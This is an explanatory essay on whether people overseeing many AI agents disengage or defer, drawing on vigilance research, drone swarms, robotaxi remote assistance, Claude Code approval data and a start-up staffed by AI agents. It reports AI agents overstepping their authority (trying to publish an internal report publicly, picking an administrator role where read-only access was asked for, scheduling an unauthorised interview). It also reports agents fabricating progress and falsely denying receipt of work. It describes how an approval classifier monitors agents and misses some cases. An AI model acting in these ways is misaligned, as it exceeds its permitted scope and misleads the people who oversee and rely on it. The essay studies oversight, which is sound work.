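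Average workload can hide this problem. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from tests of a single robot that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but cautions that these averages do not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance got much worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, one person could handle about 22 robots on the most demanding task, if no two robots needed attention at the same time.

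Cummings and Mitchell tested their correction with 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, who each supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions. The software ranged from a plain table of times to a system that armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Including waiting time reduced the predicted number of drones one operator could handle by up to 67%, and by 36% even with the most automated system.

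Drones waited an average of 35 seconds in queues but 264 seconds for an operator to notice that they needed help. Cummings and Mitchell counted a problem as unnoticed when the operator was not working on anything else, so the longer delay occurred while operators seemed to be free. Some may have been reading or thinking, since the software could track only their actions on the screen. The exact figures are also uncertain because only three people used each version of the software.

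One version of the software highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. People who used it became fixated on perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. A tool that helps an overseer decide which agent to look at could have the same effect.

### Lapses of attention

Operators miss things even when they have enough time. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and about 25% in the second. Each person watched only one dial, so being outnumbered can't explain this loss of vigilance.

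People also miss a larger share of the things they look for when those things are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Overseers of reliable agents are also looking for something rare. If these rates applied to agents' work, an overseer would miss 35 errors in a thousand requests from an agent that was wrong half the time, and three in a thousand from one that was wrong 1% of the time. Better agents would still mean fewer missed errors, but the overseer would catch a smaller share of the errors they made.

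Automation complacency, in which people check a system too little because it usually works, looks most like deference. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh studied it in 1993 with a flight simulation in which people steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. People caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 80% when its reliability kept changing. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. They relied on the automation because they had other work to do, not out of deference to an opinion or a group.

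In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem that develops more slowly. Automation leaves people to take over when something goes wrong, but deprives them of the daily practice that would make them good at it. The first operators of an automated plant can draw on skills from the years when they ran it by hand, but their successors may never acquire those skills. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues found some evidence of lost skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of procedures before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the fall.

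These findings account for most of the disengagement and deference that the social explanation predicts, but not for status threat. They also suggest that adding agents won't always make oversight worse, which a theory based on rarity would not predict. Cummings and Mitchell note that people with too little to do can get bored and lose track of a situation, so someone supervising two reliable agents may check them less well than someone supervising five.

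### One commander and a hundred robots

The American defence research agency DARPA tested how many robots one person could control in its OFFSET programme, which sent swarms of drones and small ground vehicles into mock towns on army bases. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the last exercise, in November 2021. Two commanders generally took turns directing the swarm through a virtual-reality headset. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, speech and background noise.

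Only about 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) were above the threshold for overload. The longest period of overload lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. It came while the communications network was failing and the team was restarting the system with 30 simulated vehicles, so the cause was probably the network failure rather than the size of the swarm.

Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. That is fair for this system, but the commander rarely dealt with a hundred separate robots. A typical order was to survey a building, and the software could choose which vehicles to send. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* explains that this helps because a single command to many robots takes much less interaction time per robot. One commander felt "red lined" when they couldn't trust the software to choose and had to pick each vehicle by hand. Both commanders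 had helped to develop the system, and other people changed the batteries, watched for danger and passed on messages. The study measured workload, not how many problems the commanders missed, so the 3% figure doesn't show that they kept track of everything.

The exercise also produced some evidence of social pressure. On the day when important visitors watched, the commander rated their stress at seven, the maximum, about fifteen minutes before the mission began. Stress stayed high for most of the visit and fell after the visitors left. The team had planned an unusually busy opening for the visitors, so dread of the work may explain some of the stress. Still, this resembles Kanter's performance pressure, with the human visitors as the audience rather than the hundred robots.

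In the final session the two commanders worked together, each with half of the team's area. The commander the researchers measured was never overloaded, but gave some of their highest stress ratings of the exercise. Both commanders said the stress came from having to select simulated vehicles without launching real ones by mistake. The ratings therefore don't necessarily contradict Sachdeva's finding that people need at least one other person on the team, which might suggest that company would help.

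In the laboratory study *From One to Many* (2024), people who worked with a larger number of active robots found the task harder and felt more keyed up, but the number of robots had no significant effect on how good or bad they felt. This suggests that being outnumbered by machines may not be unpleasant in itself, though the experiment could have missed a small effect.

### Seventy people and 3,000 robotaxis

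Robotaxi companies have much higher ratios of vehicles to people. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any given time in February 2026 and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The fleet includes cars that are parked or charging, so the number on the road per assistant is lower. Waymo also provided over 400,000 rides a week. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, or about 106 seconds per ride.

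One assistant can serve many cars because assistants answer questions from the cars instead of watching them. According to Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), a car sends a question when it meets something ambiguous, and an available assistant certified for that kind of question answers it, usually within seconds. The car keeps driving while it waits, settles the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers, and can reject the advice. After answering, the assistant returns to a "work assignment pool" to wait for a question from another car.

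Nobody has to watch a screen for hours in case something goes wrong, which removes much of the problem Mackworth studied. But the car has to recognise when it needs help. The drone operators lost most time to problems they hadn't noticed, and a car that is confident in a wrong reading of a situation may never ask for help. AI agents that decide when to consult an overseer have the same weakness.

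The fan-out of a Waymo assistant is unknown. Senator Edward J. Markey's office reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in. An assistant who spent 20 seconds on each question would be fully occupied by 43 cars if each car sent a question about every 14 minutes. The actual rate could be far lower, leaving assistants idle for much of their shift.

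Remote assistants can make mistakes even when they only answer short questions. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. According to the NTSB, the US transport safety investigator, the assistant, who was in Michigan, replied "No", and the car acted on that answer and drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash. One wrong answer isn't enough to tell whether the assistant was overloaded, careless or misled by the picture. But the assistant was answering a single question and wasn't part of a team of cars, so the mistake is hard to attribute to feeling outnumbered.

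### Named agents against an unnamed queue

The assistants in Waymo's pool are far outnumbered by machines but experience the work as a series of questions, which suggests a way to separate the two explanations. An experiment could give two groups of overseers identical requests from eighteen AI agents, at the same pace and with the same planted errors. One group would see the requests in a plain queue, while the other would see them posted in a team chat by eighteen colleagues with names and pictures.

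The groups should approve different numbers of errors only if social position matters. Doubling the pace for half of each group would show how much workload matters and whether it changes the effect of social position. For example, names might lead people to go along with the team only when they are hurried.

Tsuchiya and Baba came closest to this when they gave their AI advisers names and faces, and they found no sign that people followed their advice more. But each person had only three advisers and no queue building up.

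The two displays would have to differ only in their social features. Names help an overseer remember which agent made a mistake last time, a benefit unrelated to belonging, so the plain queue would need stable labels such as "source 7". The requests would also need the same wording in both groups, because friendly messages take longer to read.

The experiment should also ask overseers how strongly they identify with the team and whether they fear for their standing. If the people with named agents felt less secure but caught just as many errors, Kanter's theory would have correctly predicted part of how the job feels, but it would be little use for predicting whether oversight works.

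The main obstacle is the size of the experiment. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share of errors caught from 70% to 60%, each group would need to face about 350 planted errors, and more if some people are consistently better at spotting them. Wolfe's results suggest that the errors must be rare, or people will catch more of them than they would at work. If one request in a hundred contained an error, each group would have to check 35,000 requests, which would take 350 hours at 36 seconds each. A company whose overseers already handle thousands of requests a day could run the experiment more cheaply by changing the display for half of those overseers.

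## Programmers who approve the work of many coding agents

AI agents outnumber people most clearly in software development, where one programmer may have several agents working on different tasks at once. The tools log approvals, refusals and interruptions, and these logs are some of the best direct evidence on whether outnumbered overseers disengage. Most published figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and gains if customers believe they can safely supervise it less.

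### Plans, permissions and finished changes

A programmer typically gives an agent a task, such as fixing a bug, and turns to another agent while the first one works. The programmer can check each agent's work at three points. The agent may propose a plan before it starts, ask permission to run a particular command, and submit its finished changes, known as a pull request, for review before they are added to the main program.

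Reading everything an agent writes takes a long time. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and each prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output. At 250 words a minute, reading all the output would take about 38 minutes per session, or more than three hours for someone running five sessions at once.

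Until August 2026, Claude Code required approval by default, but users could write rules to let certain commands through or switch off approval requests entirely. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of active command-line users had written such a rule by June, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off. Many of the rules let Claude Code run any program in Python or another common language, which in practice allows almost anything.

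On August 14, Anthropic made automatic approval the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In "auto mode", a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's systems. After a block, the agent usually tries another approach or asks the user. Manual approval returns after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

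Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's reasons for them, so the agent can't use those reasons to get an action approved. In Anthropic's tests, a version that also received the agent's messages and the results of its actions was worse at catching agents that went beyond their instructions. Human overseers usually see the agent's reasons. A plausible argument for a bad action could sway even someone who works with a single agent, so deferring to one wouldn't show that the person felt outnumbered.

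### Approval fatigue

Anthropic suspects that approval fatigue is common, because Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Its earlier post on auto mode put the figure at 93%.

A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of how carefully someone reviews. If 990 of 1,000 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 99%, and someone who never looks approves 100%. The difference between the two reported approval rates is also hard to interpret, because the agents improved in the meantime and the rates may cover different users.

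An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. They compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

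| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it missed, probably because some commands were hard for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

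Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The 5% is only slightly higher than the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse. Testers and ordinary users aren't strictly comparable, but it looks as though testers late in a session could barely tell a dangerous command from a safe one.

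The experiment measured the effect of more requests, not more agents, but having more agents makes requests arrive faster. In the earlier example of two people with eighteen agents, each person receives 18 requests an hour and would reach the fiftieth in less than three hours. Someone with one of those agents would take 25 hours. If the number of requests is what wears people down, the agent-to-human ratio matters only because it affects how quickly requests arrive.

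The testers also had nothing to lose, since the code wasn't theirs and approving the command did no damage. People might look harder when their own files are at risk. To study real projects, Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent did something the user had not explicitly asked for that was as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, but some people evidently approve harmful actions on their own projects too.

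Anthropic has advised policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action because this causes friction without necessarily improving safety, The Decoder reports. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its experiment supports it. The detection rate was 13.6%, so requiring approval would mostly create a record that somebody clicked "yes".

### Neglect or a better use of attention

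Users approve nearly every command, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. If they approved commands because they had stopped caring or disliked contradicting agents, they would presumably accept the plans as well.

It does fit how people and agents divide the work. In the 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Users may be saving their attention for the choices they regard as theirs. Part of the difference also arises because rejecting a plan can just mean wanting something else, and it wastes little work if the agent hasn't started.

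Experts also handed over more work at a time than novices. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions, and an expert's set off twelve. Yet experts got better results. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved their aim and found hard evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and everyone from intermediate level upwards in 28 to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else.

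These results suggest that knowing what to ask for matters more than approving each step. However, a model rated users' expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly could have lowered the user's rating. The success measure also misses errors that did not appear in the transcript.

Anthropic interprets experienced users' more frequent interruptions as a sign that they are watching for trouble. But some of the interruptions may occur because users who have turned off approval requests can't stop the agent by refusing a command, so they have to interrupt it.

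The main weakness of concentrating on plans is that some of the worst actions never appear in them. Anthropic describes three such actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. In one case, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude had to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. Anyone who approved those plans would have had no warning, and checking the finished work would have been too late to stop the report from being published.

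Stepping in only when necessary therefore makes sense only if something alerts the person when they are needed. In auto mode the classifier does this, so it is more reasonable for people to approve fewer actions themselves. People who just switched the requests off had no such protection, and "neglect" seems a fair word for what they did. The classifier doesn't fully replace a person, however. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

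Comparing how people handle risky and harmless actions could distinguish neglect from good judgement, which total approvals and interruptions can't do. A selective overseer would refuse few actions overall, but would often refuse dangerous ones and take longer over them. A neglectful overseer would approve both kinds equally fast. The comparison should also count the errors people catch when they review finished changes, because someone who pays no attention to the commands may still check the result carefully.

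Companies that run these tools have most of the necessary logs, but someone would have to label the dangerous actions or plant them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes public measures of how well the company can oversee its agents, and says that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data. Those evaluators would be well placed to publish separate refusal rates for risky and harmless actions.

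### More to read than anyone can read

The people in Anthropic's report on its own workforce are much more heavily outnumbered by agents than most of its customers are. In the research organisation, agents worked nineteen hours for every employee hour, compared with six across the company, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the report. People therefore worked 5% of the total hours there, well within the range Kanter called skewed.

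*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the report's estimates of how long it would take one person to read what their agents write in a week. The last column assumes a 40-hour week.

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of the working week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
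| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent 40 hours only reading would get through about 9% of the output. Most of it probably doesn't need reading, but the engineer has to decide what to skip without having seen it. The lack of time is enough to explain why people in that position leave most of their agents' work unread, without any theory of groups.

Comparing departments could also provide a rough test of whether limited attention causes people to miss errors. Engineers have 35 times as much to read as people in marketing, so if it does, they should miss a much larger share of their agents' errors. The comparison would have to account for automated testing, which works for code but not for most marketing copy.

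Agents at Anthropic also spend most of each session waiting for a person, which resembles the queues that limit how many drones one operator can handle. But an idle agent costs much less than an idle drone. Hochstein notes that the report doesn't discuss whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. Some agents may have waited only because people had more important things to do.

Employees have responded by putting more effort into managing agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that show what they are doing. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that its share of employees' interactive Claude sessions rose from 10% to 22%. Hochstein puts the share at 29% in infrastructure, the highest of any group. Some employees write performance reviews of their agents. Others have one agent review another's output, or use an agent to sort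 the other agents' requests.

This suggests that people are still engaged, since those who had lost interest would be unlikely to build new tools for supervision. But the figure counts sessions, not hours, and it includes both checking agents and building systems that check them in a person's place. It doesn't show whether people look at more or less of the agents' work than they used to.

One reason for the sorting is that agents are poor at judging urgency. An engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding wound. Hochstein connects this to a long-standing principle in automation research that a machine can coordinate with people only if it has some model of what they are doing. An overseer who learns that most alarms are trivial will answer all of them more slowly, including the serious ones. This would also happen with a single agent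 that raised many false alarms.

In the report, engineers' commits (saved sets of changes to the code) reached 5.1 times their December 2025 level per person. If engineers spent no more time on review than before, each commit would get about a fifth of the attention. According to the Korean summary, people deleted or reversed code written by agents no more often than code written by people. But people don't reverse mistakes they haven't noticed, so this rate could stay the same or even fall if they checked the code less carefully.

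### Tired of supervising

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026. They asked about "AI brain fry", which they define as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's capacity. HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* reports that 14% of those who used AI at work had experienced it. People described a buzzing feeling, mental fog or a kind of hangover.

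Workers who used several AI tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk of "brain fry," according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). The researchers linked the condition to more errors, decision fatigue and a stronger intention to quit. Workers who used more tools were not always more productive, Fortune (2026) reports.

The survey supports the idea that supervising many agents is tiring, but it can't show that the agents cause the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may both use more agents and be more tired. The definition of brain fry also assumes that the fatigue comes from limited mental capacity, but someone worn out by feeling like the only person among machines might well have said yes to the same question.

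A better survey would ask separately about the number of agents, the number of requests and whether the agents feel like colleagues. Brain fry, at 14%, also seems much rarer than uncritical approval. More than eight in ten of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command. People missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so most of these testers probably weren't exhausted, and habit may cause more of the misses than fatigue does.

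### Kanter's other predictions

Kanter's theory, applied to overseers, suggested that people might be confined to the role of approver. That role shrank sharply for many Claude Code users when Anthropic changed a default setting, as one would expect if procedures rather than stereotypes had created it. Their remaining work is mostly deciding what the agents should do, which is a broader job.

Employees at Anthropic don't seem to be getting more isolated from other people. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of that reflects the company's growth, but meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. Sachdeva's experiment suggested that people in mostly AI teams need human company, and these employees seem to be getting more of it. More meetings may reduce isolation, but they also leave less time to check the agents' work.

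Kanter's account of visibility is a closer match. According to the workforce report, work done in direct messages and unlogged meetings is "invisible, confusing, and discouraged" at a company full of agents, probably because agents can't use information that nobody wrote down. But this leaves employees fewer places to work unobserved, and one spoke of "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. That pressure comes from the company's expectations, however, and would exist even if each person had only one agent.

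The workforce figures give people reason to fear for their standing. Junior employees fell from 21% to 14% of the technical staff, and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. One design team that wrote short pieces of text for the company's website began using AI for this in the spring, then moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year at the company were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025.

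None of these figures shows that anyone felt a status threat. The writers may have preferred their new work, and people who change departments at a fast-growing company are often moving up. If the threat is real, it should be stronger among junior programmers, whose well-defined tasks are the easiest to give to agents, than among senior programmers who work with the same number of agents. Kanter's theory doesn't explain that difference, because both groups are equally outnumbered.

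Hiring managers at Anthropic now look more for judgement and the ability to work independently than for technical expertise. Hochstein observes that senior engineers were once juniors, so an industry that stops hiring juniors will eventually run out of people with such judgement. The shortage would hurt oversight even if each remaining engineer had only a few agents to check.

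## A start-up with one person and five AI colleagues

In the summer of 2025 the American journalist Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a company in which all his colleagues were AI agents. His co-founders were Kyle, the chief executive, and Megan, the head of marketing. Ash ran technology, Jennifer ran human resources, and Tyler had a junior job in sales. With one person and five agents, the company was 17% human, nearly what Kanter called a skewed group. It released a product, Sloth Surf, which sends an agent to watch videos or scroll through social media for the user.

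Ratliff gave each agent a name, a voice and its own memory, and talked to them like colleagues. If being outnumbered by agents affects people socially, HurumoAI is a likely place to see this.

But Ratliff was also making a podcast about the company. In the first episode of Shell Game (2025), his technical adviser, a Stanford student named Maty Bohacek, suggests watching the agents and stopping them if anything goes wrong. Ratliff answers that he wants things to go "absolutely insane". Most overseers want to avoid mishaps, so the number at HurumoAI is a poor guide to how many an ordinary company would have.

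### Triggers, memories and invented progress

The first versions of Kyle and Megan could only talk on the phone and did not remember earlier calls. Kyle promised Ratliff a market report that it had no way to write.

Ratliff and Bohacek then rebuilt the agents on Lindy, a platform for making AI assistants, and connected them to email and the chat program Slack. Ratliff explains how the agents worked in Shell Game's *Episode 2* (2025). When a message came in, the agent decided whether to respond and consulted a document that served as its memory. It could then search the web or check a calendar before replying. Afterward, it added a summary of the exchange to its memory.

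The agents did nothing unless something triggered them. In Shell Game's *Episode 4* (2025), Ratliff compares them to office workers who stare into space until somebody walks past and asks for something. He was spending too much of his day prompting them, so he set up calendar entries that prompted them to act and to check in with each other. Soon they were phoning him and one another without warning.

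Ash once called Ratliff during lunch to report that user testing had finished the previous Friday, that Alex had improved the mobile version's performance by 40% in a day, and that Sarah had marketing materials ready for review. There had been no user testing, and Alex and Sarah did not exist. When Ratliff objected, Ash apologised, then apologised again by email without being asked.

Ratliff had already tried telling the agents to state only facts that were in their memories. Bohacek said the agents made things up because developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, and people prefer answers that sound helpful. The memories made the problem worse. Ratliff's original instructions described Kyle as hard-working, and each time Kyle claimed to have worked all weekend, the claim went into its memory as another fact about itself. Ratliff eventually had to remove false claims from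 hundreds of pages of memories.

In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff estimates, from impression rather than a count, that about 10% of what the agents told him was "completely made-up". If each claim independently had a 10% chance of being false, a report with ten claims would be entirely true only 35% of the time. But Ash's fabrications came in a cluster, so most reports may have been sound and a few worthless. Either way, Ratliff had to work out which parts to believe.

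None of Kanter's concepts fits the fabrications, since a single agent that made things up would have caused the same trouble. Ratliff also did not defer to Ash, whose report he doubted at once. HurumoAI's agents were erratic enough to keep him suspicious, much as changing reliability kept people alert in the flight-simulator study. An agent that made something up only once a month might have fooled him more easily.

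Ratliff did let one decision stand. A woman who wanted an internship emailed Kyle on a Sunday, and Kyle offered her an interview the next morning, although Jennifer was in charge of hiring. Ratliff was offline at the time and found out later. At 9:30 that night Kyle phoned the applicant and began the interview, but the call cut off because Ratliff had left a 60-second limit in place after a test. She complained by email, and Kyle replied that somebody else must have called her.

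Ratliff came closest to deferring here, when he accepted a decision that the agent had no authority to make. But he gives no sign of having felt outnumbered. Kyle had already arranged the interview, so stopping it would have meant withdrawing an invitation. A single agent with an email account could have put Ratliff in the same position.

### The off-site meeting

One Monday in June, Ratliff asked in the company chat what everyone had done at the weekend. Several agents described hikes they could not have taken. He joked that it sounded like an off-site meeting in the making, and the agents started planning one. He logged off to do some work and came back two hours later to more than 150 messages about it. He asked the agents to stop, but his messages triggered more replies. They stopped only when they had used up the $30 of credit in the company's Lindy account.

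Unlike the fabrications, this chain of replies required several agents. If each of the five had answered every message from anyone else, Ratliff's joke would have brought five replies, those would have brought 20 more, and those another 80. The real agents replied less often, but they kept prompting each other to reply. A single agent would usually have answered Ratliff and waited.

The number of agents therefore mattered because their messages took up Ratliff's attention, not because of how he felt about being outnumbered. During a later burst of messages, he had to pull his car off the road, with his children in the back, because more than 50 had arrived. The volume also gave a false impression of many opinions. Megan and Tyler ran on the same model with the same settings, and at one point they praised the idea of "outdoor debugging" in almost identical words.

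Bohacek wrote a program for meetings that made the agents take turns and limited how many they had. A ten-minute meeting of four agents cost 40 cents. Ratliff could now silence the majority whenever he liked, which no saleswoman at Indsco could do to the salesmen.

### Loneliness and acceptance

Ratliff told Scientific American that this was "quite a lonely way to operate a business". That fits Sachdeva's finding that people identify less with teams made up mostly of agents. But he had said at the outset that start-ups can be lonely even with human partners, and he had spent seven unhappy years running one. We also don't know how he would have felt working with one agent or with five people.

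In Shell Game's *Episode 8* (2026), he calls his meetings with Bohacek a breath of fresh air after a week of the agents' flattery. He seems to have missed something that the agents couldn't offer. If so, having fewer agents would not have helped.

When Ratliff admitted to Megan, one of the AI agents, that he had been recording everything for a podcast, it replied that this felt like a matter of trust. Although he had created Megan himself, he felt a moment of guilt and said the scolding stung. An overseer can evidently mind an agent's disapproval, which normative conformity requires. Megan's disapproval didn't change what Ratliff did, since the first episode was already out.

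By November Ratliff had learned which messages sent the agents into a spiral, and he no longer minded when they didn't do what he wanted. He may have been starting to disengage, but he could have been less annoyed without paying less attention, and he was still removing falsehoods from their memories. Nobody measured whether he caught fewer of their fabrications than he had in June.

At the end of the season, Ratliff stepped back and gave his role to an AI agent that spoke as him, the clearest case of disengagement at HurumoAI. He explained that the agents still reminded him why he disliked running a company, with its meetings, marketing plans and complaining customers. Replacing himself also suited the ending of the podcast, which was about replacing people.

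While Ratliff was in charge, much of his work was prompting the agents, correcting them and doing jobs they couldn't do, such as passing the tests that websites use to block bots. His role was narrow because of the software's limits, and no one had a stereotype of what he was good for, so it differed from the role encapsulation Kanter found in the sales force she studied.

### A human intern with AI bosses

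Ratliff needed someone to handle social media, and he wanted another person to experience working with the agents. He hired an intern, Julia, for 20 hours a week, with Megan as her supervisor. This reversed the usual oversight arrangement by giving the agents the authority. Julia was a newcomer with little power and, as far as she knew, the only human in the company. In those respects she was more like a saleswoman at Indsco than Ratliff was.

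All the applicants knew they would be working with AI agents. Julia did not know about Ratliff, who read her messages and sometimes told Megan what to write. Shell Game's *Episode 7* (2026) includes recordings of her calls and readings of her messages, so listeners can distinguish what she did from how others interpreted it.

Julia started her internship in early October, posted one greeting on Slack and stopped using it. She promised work by a Monday, and later wrote that she had sent samples. Ratliff searched the agents' inboxes and found nothing. Julia missed a scheduled call, said she'd had a pet emergency, and missed the next call too. Ratliff decided to end the internship, and Megan told her by voicemail.

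Two weeks later Megan, relying on an outdated memory, sent Julia a meeting reminder. "You randomly fired me," Julia replied. Megan denied it, even after Julia offered to send the voicemail transcript. Ratliff stepped in, and after some argument about who was at fault, Julia came back for three more weeks.

This time Julia delivered a 400-word social media plan on the day it was due. Megan insisted for several minutes that the plan had not arrived, though it was in the inbox. Jennifer sent about ten near-identical greetings in two minutes. When Julia complained to the whole company about bot messages, Tyler answered that it was "a real person". Julia later published two posts on LinkedIn. She stopped replying to the agents as her contract ended, and never answered Ratliff when he wrote to her about the podcast.

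Bohacek guessed that Julia "was just playing us", because people his age know the weaknesses of these models, but he added that intent is hard to judge. Ratliff had suspected Julia of this early on, and rather admired it.

Other explanations could account for much of Julia's conduct. One document Megan sent her wouldn't open, and Ratliff discovered that the company had been sending some emails meant for her to a nonexistent address. Julia also reported a second, personal emergency near the end. The missing samples are harder to explain, but people with human bosses also claim to have sent work they haven't finished.

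Her missed calls and long silences look like disengagement, but she also asked Ash and Jennifer for a longer or full-time job and said she wanted to be part of "something big", which suggests she had not given up on the team. Ratliff hired only one intern, so there is nobody to compare her with. A second intern with the same duties but a single AI supervisor would have helped to show whether the number of agents mattered.

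Julia showed the agents very little deference. She told Ash that the website felt gimmicky, and when Megan denied receiving the plan, she told it "You are lying". The agents did defer to her. Ash welcomed nearly everything she suggested. When she said that one of Megan's emails had sounded passive-aggressive, Megan agreed and apologised, although Ratliff, who had prompted the email, thought it was gentle.

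Julia was highly visible at HurumoAI. The company recorded her calls, and Ratliff had every agent alert him whenever it had contact with her, so she was watched more closely than most interns. She knew about the recordings but not about Ratliff. Yet she told Kyle, in an interview for the company's podcast, that compared with working for people, "I don't feel judged for my ideas." Kanter's theory predicts the opposite for someone so rare. Julia was hoping for a longer contract and may have been polite, but in the same interview she complained about her messy first weeks and the lack of structure, so she was evidently willing to criticise.

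Julia did come to have a role based on being human. She pointed out that she seemed to be the only person there and offered to tell the agents what would and wouldn't work. This resembles Izraeli's status specialist, who looks after the needs of her own group, but Julia proposed the role herself to argue for a bigger job.

She also asked Ash to reassure her that the company wouldn't use her ideas to train an AI system and then get rid of her. That worry is a form of status threat. Competition theory explains it better than rarity does, because a single agent that learned her job would be enough to replace her.

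Many of Julia's difficulties came from faults in agents built on 2025 models. Bohacek thought the agents were easy to trick because they had no sense of time, did not learn from experience and had no stable sense of self. Faults like these can disappear quickly. About a month after the company's website went up, Lindy gave its agents the ability to code, and Ash could write an app it had previously only been able to discuss.

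The lack of deference may not last either. Julia could easily contradict her AI supervisor because she had the voicemail and the sent email to prove it wrong. A more capable AI boss would make fewer mistakes that an intern could disprove so easily.

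## A company with more agents than employees

ClickUp, which makes project management software, is a more ordinary company than HurumoAI. In January 2026 it began rebuilding its work around AI agents. By May it had about 3,000 agents and 1,300 employees, a ratio of about 2.3 to one, although Lazzaro calls it roughly three to one.

That mix is too even to test Kanter's theory, but ClickUp is useful for examining status threat because it changed what it pays and praises people for while it was adding agents. Most of the published detail comes from one marketing employee and the chief executive, Zeb Evans, whose company sells agents like these. Other staff may see the changes differently.

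Employees used to draft documents, evaluate data and read email. Agents now do much of that work, while employees tell them what to do and review the results. Arianna Young, who works in marketing, built an agent called Wall-E to coordinate the speakers and scheduling for webinars, and now runs six a month instead of one. Wall-E once treated confirming a moderator as an emergency and alerted several of her colleagues, and she had it apologise to all of them.

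A chart lists every agent by name along with the employee who owns it. The owner has to make sure the agent works as intended, and the agent messages the owner when it needs information. The chart also shows what each agent costs, including one that costs $9 per run.

Staff who want a decision from Evans must first work through the problem with an agent trained to stand in for him. Evans admits this was jarring. He no longer checks email, chat threads or project dashboards himself, because another agent reads them and decides what he needs to know. He may therefore hear about an employee's good work only if an agent selects it.

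ClickUp has given monthly performance awards since 2022. The awards include shares, and the company gives about five a month. In the past year it changed the criteria to favour employees who use AI to get outsized results. Evans says that rewards matter because it can be scary to think "This is going to replace me".

### The layoffs and the hiring since

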